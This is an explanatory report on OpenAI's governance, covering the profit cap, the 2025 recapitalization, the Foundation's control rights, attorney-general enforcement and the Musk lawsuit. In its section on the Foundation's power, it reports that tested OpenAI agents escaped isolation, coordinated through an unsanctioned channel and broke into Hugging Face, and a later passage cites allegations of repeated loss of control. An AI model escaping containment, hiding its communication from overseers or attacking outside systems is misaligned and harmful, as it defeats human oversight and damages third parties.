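OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's charter, a short statement of principles, ahead of their own returns, even if this cost them their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork, and a later version suggested that investors view their money "in the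 spirit of a donation". OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors received little or nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

The rules also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 worked for the partnership. If all three held stakes, the other five would have decided how much investors and staff received. The rules were less clear about indirect interests. Reid Hoffman was a director and his charitable foundation was an early investor, but OpenAI didn't explain whether he could vote on payouts.

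### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI called its new form a "capped-profit" company. It negotiated a cap with each limited partner, and first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would not reach the cap until the investment had returned $1 billion. If the investment returned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

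Very few start-up investments return 100 times the money, so in most cases the cap would have cost investors nothing. But OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. Nearly all of the money would then have gone to the nonprofit.

OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors as the risk fell, but it has never published the full terms. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the cap reaches 144 times the original investment after two increases, and the nonprofit's share of the $1.5 billion falls from $500 million to $60 million. After a third increase, the cap is about 173 times, or $1.73 billion, and the nonprofit gets nothing. After ten increases, the cap is about 619 times. Few investments grow by 20% a year for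 long, so a cap that rises this fast limits investors' returns only if the company pays out early or grows even faster.

### The plan to give up control

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace the capped interests with ordinary shares. It argued that investors putting in sums this large expected conventional equity, and some had attached deadlines to their money. Under its December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of its shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science, but would have no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports from January 2025 that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending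 on which of two recent valuations one uses.

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days. Musk owned a competitor and was already suing OpenAI, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if the nonprofit kept its assets and its mission. The bid may well have been a tactic, but it made the December plan harder to defend. The nonprofit needed a fair price for what it gave up, and Musk's group had offered more than three times the reported $30 billion. OpenAI could answer that a hostile competitor's bid is poor evidence of value, but the bid was for control as well as a share of the profits, and the nonprofit was about to give up control too.

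Not For Private Gain recounts a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. Such rights keep out a hostile buyer, but they also protect the existing directors, whether or not they care much about the mission.

OpenAI dropped the central part of its plan in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also promised that the nonprofit would become a significant shareholder. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not when many good companies were competing. That September, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would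 be worth more than $100 billion.

### What the Foundation holds now

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft's roughly 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. The Decoder notes that Microsoft previously had a reported claim on about 49% of OpenAI's profits.

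The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to get more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI describes the possible addition as significant but hasn't published the number.

OpenAI's Class N stock is the special share that lets the Foundation appoint directors. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, it also lets the Foundation remove them and obliges OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written consent for six kinds of decision:

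- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing the clause in its charter that states the mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that votes for directors, with an exception for some shares used in acquisitions
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

The list doesn't include choosing the chief executive, approving the budget or selling more ordinary stock. The Foundation can influence those decisions through the directors it picks, but they don't require its consent, so a funding round can dilute its 26% stake without a separate vote by the Foundation. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock after notifying the state.

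This table compares the nonprofit's position before and after the recapitalization. It draws on the California agreement and on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two structures.

| | 2019–2025 | Since October 2025 | Effect on the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Ran the business through its own board | Appoints directors and consents to six kinds of decision | Lost |
| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Ahead of profit in safety and security decisions only | Lost |
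| Investors' power over directors | None | Two thirds of the stock can remove a director | Lost |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right | Lost |
| Very large profits | Everything above the caps | No claim beyond its stock and warrant | Lost |
| Ordinary ownership | About 2%, according to a 2023 report | 26% at closing | Gained |
| Warrant | None | More shares if the price rises over tenfold | Gained |
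| Help from the company | No published right to it | Staff, research and models, free of charge | Gained |

The nonprofit's gains are mostly financial, and its losses mostly concern control. It still did better on nearly every item than it would have under the December 2024 plan. Its right to the company's help is also stronger than it looks, because the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs if the two sides disagree.

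The row on AGI may matter most to people who took the original mission literally. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI technology, and Microsoft's license excluded that technology, so the nonprofit could in theory have built AGI and then declined to sell it. Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, calls the end of this arrangement a "poignant loss" but accepts that the arrangement would be hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

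### Whether 26% was a fair exchange

The nonprofit's old and new financial claims pay off in different circumstances. The most that holders of capped interests could together have received is secret, but this example assumes it was $1 trillion and leaves out the nonprofit's reported 2%, the warrant and any later dilution. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until total payouts passed $1 trillion, and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26% from the first dollar.

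| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part, old terms | Nonprofit's part, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two claims are worth the same when payouts reach about 1.35 times the combined caps, whatever the caps are (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The nonprofit gains from the exchange below that point, but gives up most of the money far above it, in the outcomes the cap was meant for. If the caps were rising by 20% a year, the break-even point was rising too, and the old claim was worth less than it first appears.

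Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* relays Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was selling its claim on a future in which AGI makes trillions. OpenAI points to the warrant, which pays out in such a future. Its directors approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. Outsiders can't judge whether the price was good because they don't know the old caps or the size of the warrant. The warrant covers the right outcomes, but it requires a tenfold gain within 15 years, which also rewards the Foundation for speed. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the Foundation's decisions about when a model is safe to release. The old claim had a similar flaw, since it was worth nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

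### Two boards with mostly the same members

A controlling charity can restrain a company only if the charity's directors are sometimes willing to disagree with the company's. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, the chief executive, also joined the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends Group board meetings without a vote. In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

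OpenAI had agreed to have a second Foundation-only director within a year, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He knows the technical subject well and has been openly skeptical of the industry's safeguards. He joined Kolter on the safety committee and, like Kolter, has no vote on the Group board.

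If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the Group board. Removing Group directors who were neglecting the mission would take a majority of six, so those two would need votes from at least four members of the board they were criticizing.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders would. The nonprofit's board also ran the business before 2025, but its only duty then was to the mission. As directors of a public benefit corporation, the shared directors must now balance the mission with stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security, and then, as directors of the charity, judge their own work.

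Other stockholders also have a check on the board. Holders of two thirds of the stock can remove a director, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the holders of about 90% of the remaining shares must vote in favor, which is nearly impossible without Microsoft's votes. If later funding rounds cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the figure drops to about 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director but not install one of their own.

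### What the Foundation has done with its power

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned five days later.

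However, in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. The committee also has the authority to stop a release altogether. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back. So the committee does affect what OpenAI does, but the testimony doesn't show what would happen if Altman or a large investor objected. OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. There is still no public case of the Foundation overruling OpenAI Group on something its managers were determined to do.

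A serious failure that summer raised doubts about how much the committee knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27 OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but said there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the break-in.

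These were safety and security decisions, the area where the charity kept the most power. OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs, and if it didn't, it couldn't have used its power to halt the tests in response. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

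Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may see the Foundation's job as narrower than its legal powers suggest. At the trial he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been giving a full account of the Foundation's role. But the Foundation has hired people to give away money and apparently none to supervise the business.

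### The Foundation's money and the planned listing

The Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than its spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), which doesn't name its source, reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in stock at the end of 2025 and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. It also reports that the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025.

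In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. Some of this money counts toward an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of the resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen joined from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving to run the health grants (Fortune, 2026). The first $100 million in life-science grants followed in April, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

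Not For Private Gain considers $1 billion a year slow. It values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion as of September 2026, so $1 billion is about half of one percent of the stake. A private foundation would have to spend 5% a year, or about $10 billion. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment, and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The Foundation has some excuse, since nearly all its wealth is stock in a private company, which is harder to sell than listed shares. It also made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive in September.

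The critics also worry that the Foundation may be covering OpenAI Group's expenses. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid their share from company funds. A Foundation grant that OpenAI Group would otherwise have made saves the company money but does nothing extra for the public.

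The Foundation's stake is probably now below 26%. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gives a valuation of $852 billion in June 2026, 26% of which would be about $222 billion. The lower figure of about $200 billion suggests a stake of around 23%, which would fit with dilution from new funding, but the figure is too rounded to confirm this. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. It hasn't said whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every shareholder, or give shares that the Foundation already owns, in which case the charity would bear the whole cost.

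Reports suggest that the company will go public in 2027 or sooner, which would let the Foundation sell shares for cash. Underwriters and new investors may want changes to the Class N stock first. The Foundation could refuse, since the company can't weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights, and the safety committee's contractual powers, will survive the listing.

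### Danish foundations that own companies

Charities have controlled large businesses for much longer in Denmark. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a company, usually donated by the founder. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes drugs for diabetes and obesity. The foundation owns about 28% of the company, close to the stake the OpenAI Foundation received, but has about 77% of the votes because its shares carry ten times as many votes as those on the stock market.

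Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and his colleagues found that these companies borrow less than others, replace their managers less often and survive longer. About 60% lasted 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations performed at least as well as other listed Danish companies. So a controlling owner with no private shareholders behind it doesn't seem to ruin a business, although economic theory might predict that it would.

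Part of the survival gap must come from selection. Founders typically give a foundation a company that has already done well for decades, so companies that failed early never became foundation-owned. Good founders may also be more likely to choose foundation ownership. Statistical controls for size and industry can't fully remove these selection effects.

The studies also mostly measure profit and survival, and critics of OpenAI don't fear that the Foundation will make the company unprofitable. But Hansmann and Thomsen's study of 113 Danish companies does bear on their complaint. They found better financial performance where there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the company, which includes having different people on the two boards. Their explanation is that a foundation board with some distance looks at the company as an outside owner would. If overlapping directors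 are worse at judging profits, which they can measure, they are unlikely to be better at judging faithfulness to a mission. This inference rests on a correlation among companies much older and mostly much smaller than OpenAI, but it counts against OpenAI's case for shared directors.

In October 2025, the same month as OpenAI's recapitalization, the Novo Nordisk Foundation overrode the board of Novo Nordisk, the company it controls. The company had lost ground in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted a much larger change of directors than the board did. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company's board. The foundation kept its control. However, the dispute was about commercial performance, which matters to the foundation because it depends on the company's dividends.

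The Danish foundations also began from a much stronger position than OpenAI's nonprofit. Jacobsen's brewery was profitable when he gave it away and could pay for most of its own growth, so the foundation had no investors to satisfy. The nonprofit had a research team and needed billions of dollars that only outsiders could supply.

Even Carlsberg's foundation accepted a smaller stake when the company needed a great deal of capital. Its rules had required it to own more than half of the company. In 2007 it changed them to require only a quarter of the shares, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and the foundation ended up with about 30% of the shares and roughly three quarters of the votes. Carlsberg was profitable and was paying for one large acquisition, whereas OpenAI was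 still losing money in June 2026. An analyst O'Brien quotes doubted that OpenAI could raise the capital it needed in many places other than the stock market.

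## Who can enforce the mission from outside: state attorneys general, donors and courts

If the directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group neglect the mission, someone outside OpenAI would have to sue them, and the law gives very few people the right to do that.

### Who may sue for a charity

When directors misuse an ordinary company's money, its stockholders can sue. A charity has no stockholders, and the people it serves are often too numerous and loosely defined to sue. States therefore leave most enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer and, in most states, an elected official.

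The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents nonprofits' beneficiaries under state law. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit also operates and holds assets in California, where a statute gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of charities from other states.

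A charity's directors can generally also sue on its behalf, but they are unlikely to sue over a decision they all approved. Members of the public usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, because the misuse of a charity's money does not harm them personally. This restriction also keeps charities from having to spend donations defending lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their decisions.

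Under the traditional rule, donors have no more right than strangers to sue over how a charity uses their gift, unless they reserved that right when they gave it. Some courts and legislatures have relaxed the rule, mostly for gifts with written conditions.

California's attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, requested this status for his case. Attorney General Rob Bonta refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing. When Musk asked again, Bonta's office replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports. Musk had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, so he couldn't sue as a director either and had to base his case on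 his donations.

### Gifts with and without conditions

A charitable trust is property that someone holds and must use for a particular charitable purpose. Suppose two donors each give an AI lab $1 million. The first specifies in writing that the money is for safety research that anyone can read for free, and the lab accepts. The lab holds that $1 million in trust, and spending it on a commercial chatbot would be a breach even if the chatbot fits the lab's broader mission. The second donor attaches no conditions, so the lab may spend the money on anything within its stated purpose, which may well include the chatbot.

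If the founders later take the lab's technology without paying for it, the attorney general can sue over the whole loss, because all of a charity's property must serve its purpose. The first donor might be able to sue over the first $1 million, but the second donor probably has no claim.

It was unclear which of these donors Musk resembled. His case depended partly on whether he, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had created a charitable trust through their communications while setting up OpenAI, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

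### The conditions of October 2025

Jennings and Bonta had leverage over OpenAI because they could have gone to court to oppose its recapitalization. Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Bonta's investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings credits herself and Bonta with prompting OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Both have an interest in taking the credit, but OpenAI also cited its talks with them when it dropped the plan.

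The reach of Bonta's authority over a Delaware corporation was uncertain, because courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI said it was leaving aside several legal arguments, including ones about that doctrine and the scope of his office's authority. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October, made the question less pressing. OpenAI accepted conditions and agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes about them. In return, Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization.

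The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties. If OpenAI breaks a condition, the attorney general has to ask the court for an order. Only the state and OpenAI are parties, so an outsider who notices a breach can complain to the attorney general but probably can't sue. Neither party can end the agreement alone. Jennings obtained similar commitments, and her announcement doesn't mention penalties either.

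| Condition | Who checks it | If OpenAI breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's | The Foundation, which must approve changes, and the attorney general, who gets notice | The state could sue to restore the wording |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | The company's directors and the safety committee | The state could sue, but would need evidence of what directors considered |
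| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee itself; California gets a copy of its contract with the company | The Foundation could enforce the contract, or the state could sue |
| Most company directors are independent | The company's own board | The state could sue, but the board decides who counts as independent |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Anyone who reads the list of directors | OpenAI complied in September 2026 |
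| Advance notice of major changes | The attorneys general | The state could sue to stop or reverse the change |
| Regular meetings and information | Bonta's office | The state could issue a subpoena or sue |
| Headquarters stay in California | Anyone | The state could sue, but OpenAI may leave if its directors' duties require it |

The first condition covers the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the recapitalization. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published a year later, says that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. Dropping them would break the condition only if the certificate's wording also changed. In October 2025, Jennings still described the mission as including the safe development of artificial general intelligence.

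A court would find the priority for safety hard to enforce. The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a safety or security issue, so a board could treat a release date as a purely commercial matter. Directors under pressure to earn revenue could also sincerely persuade themselves that a model was safe enough.

The memorandum has no clause requiring the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, although the Report Card also claims that it does. The Foundation could still give the committee a staff whenever it wanted, because it can call on the company's employees free of charge.

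The requirement that a majority of directors be independent is easy to meet because the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. The Report Card points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, made about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, personally owned shares in Cerebras. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. These ties don't necessarily break the requirement, since it doesn't apply to every director. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, but the trainers include the company's own compliance chief.

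The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The period starts only when the notice includes all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review it. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so he would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The review of the recapitalization took more than a year.

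The Foundation's control is guaranteed only while it holds its OpenAI Class N stock. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, so California Attorney General Rob Bonta would receive advance notice. To stop the move, he would have to argue that the directors were betraying the charity by making a choice that the memorandum leaves to them.

The other two conditions concern OpenAI's relationship with the state. Foundation directors must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Both must provide timely information about OpenAI's operations. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The headquarters condition mostly protects California's jobs and tax revenue, though it also helps keep OpenAI within reach of the state's courts.

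### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded into a business that enriched them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused his request to block OpenAI's conversion before the trial. In May 2025 she dismissed some of his claims, including false advertising, and let others go ahead.

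The attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI didn't end Musk's lawsuit, because the memorandum expressly left other litigation alone. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called it a "hastily arranged deal" that could not make OpenAI's conduct lawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). By the time of the trial, Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit one has no right to). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

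Musk changed his demands weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he wanted the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). This would have drained the charity he said he was defending. In April he asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charity instead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to the late change. By then he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit business, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

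The three-week trial began in Oakland at the end of April. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm. One of them, Sarah Eddy, argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce".

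The jury never had to choose between these accounts, because Musk had only three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide this question before trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

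On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding didn't bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies, where Musk's expert, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, was testifying.

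The jury found only that Musk sued too late, so no court has decided whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or what he could have recovered. Both sides have overstated the result. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, though the jury did not find that they had stolen one.

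The result means that other donors who object to a charity's new subsidiary may have to sue within a few years, before anyone knows whether the subsidiary will be worth anything or will crowd out the charity's original work. If they wait for clearer evidence, they may lose the right to sue.

Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). His chances look poor, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh is quoted as also thinking that successful grounds for such an appeal are very rare. Appeals like this often take more than a year, and a win may only get Musk another trial.

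### What the attorneys general did in 2026

Both attorneys general acted after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

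In mid-November, Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing models it knew were dangerous without proper safeguards or monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state has not yet proved these allegations in court.

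The lawsuit is weak evidence that anyone can enforce a charity's mission. Bonta brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against an AI company with no charity above it. Those laws allow civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't, and they don't require him to show that directors put profit ahead of the mission. But because the Foundation is a defendant, some of any penalty could come out of money meant for charity.

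The complaint gives more direct reason to doubt the memorandum's promise of timely information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the state couldn't get a full account of the incidents even with subpoenas, let alone through quarterly meetings.

The attorneys general have still achieved more than private litigants. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control and signed conditions it was unlikely to have offered unprompted, which is good evidence that the attorneys general had real power to object. Musk spent more than two years in court and won no order against OpenAI. His lawsuit did make useful information public, including Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models and, according to the Report Card, executives' stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.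 Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings as OpenAI prepares for a listing.

The states' power to object mattered most before the recapitalization closed, when OpenAI needed something from them. Enforcing the conditions now depends on whether officials have the time, money and will. The Foundation pays California's costs only for reviewing the major changes that require notice, so the state has to pay for everyday monitoring itself, including any monitoring of safety tests like those that went wrong in July.

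Officials may also be reluctant to confront a company they want to keep in their state. In his statement on the recapitalization, Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he won. AI companies and their backers can also try to influence who supervises them. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. Bonta's lawsuit shows that an attorney general may act despite such pressures, but if a successor loses interest, nobody else can enforce the memorandum on California's behalf.

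## The board's power to dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

A board of directors can replace a company's chief executive by a vote, without help from a court or an attorney general. The OpenAI nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and by the night of November 21 it had agreed to take him back. The directors reversed the decision themselves because they could not keep the company together without him.

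### Seats, vacancies and conflicts

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors. Three left within months: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink. *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, lists the six who remained. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

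Sutskever and the three independent directors eventually voted to dismiss Altman. The table shows whether four votes would be enough on boards of different sizes, if dismissal requires a majority of all directors.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Are four votes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | No |
| After the three departures | 6 | 4 | Yes, with none to spare |
| If one supporter of Altman had then joined | 7 | 4 | Yes, with none to spare |
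| If two had joined | 8 | 5 | No |

In a sworn deposition in October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Directors' departures made it feasible, although by his account each left for a different reason.

A majority of the board could also add or remove directors, and the board answered to nobody else, so the directors decided whether to fill the empty seats. Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner. Sutskever said he had also supported it at one point, after she published an October 2023 article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. Without her, the three co-founders would have held three of the five remaining seats, and Sutskever's vote would have decided the matter either way.

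OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, but that rule dealt with only one kind of conflict. In February 2023 Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, and Brockman wanted D'Angelo to leave the board or at least stay out of some decisions, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. D'Angelo kept his seat. Zilis had close personal and professional ties to Musk, and left the board after he started xAI. Local News Matters (2026) reports that when Musk quit the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay friendly with OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he said she should. Two years later, Altman invited her to become a director.

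Even a board without conflicts depends on executives for information. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial, said that a nonprofit's board is meant to oversee its managers. A board can't easily do that if the chief executive controls what the directors hear. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she first heard of it because an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The accounts differ on the source, but in both, management did not tell the board in advance. Zilis, then a director, also testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

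### The case against Altman

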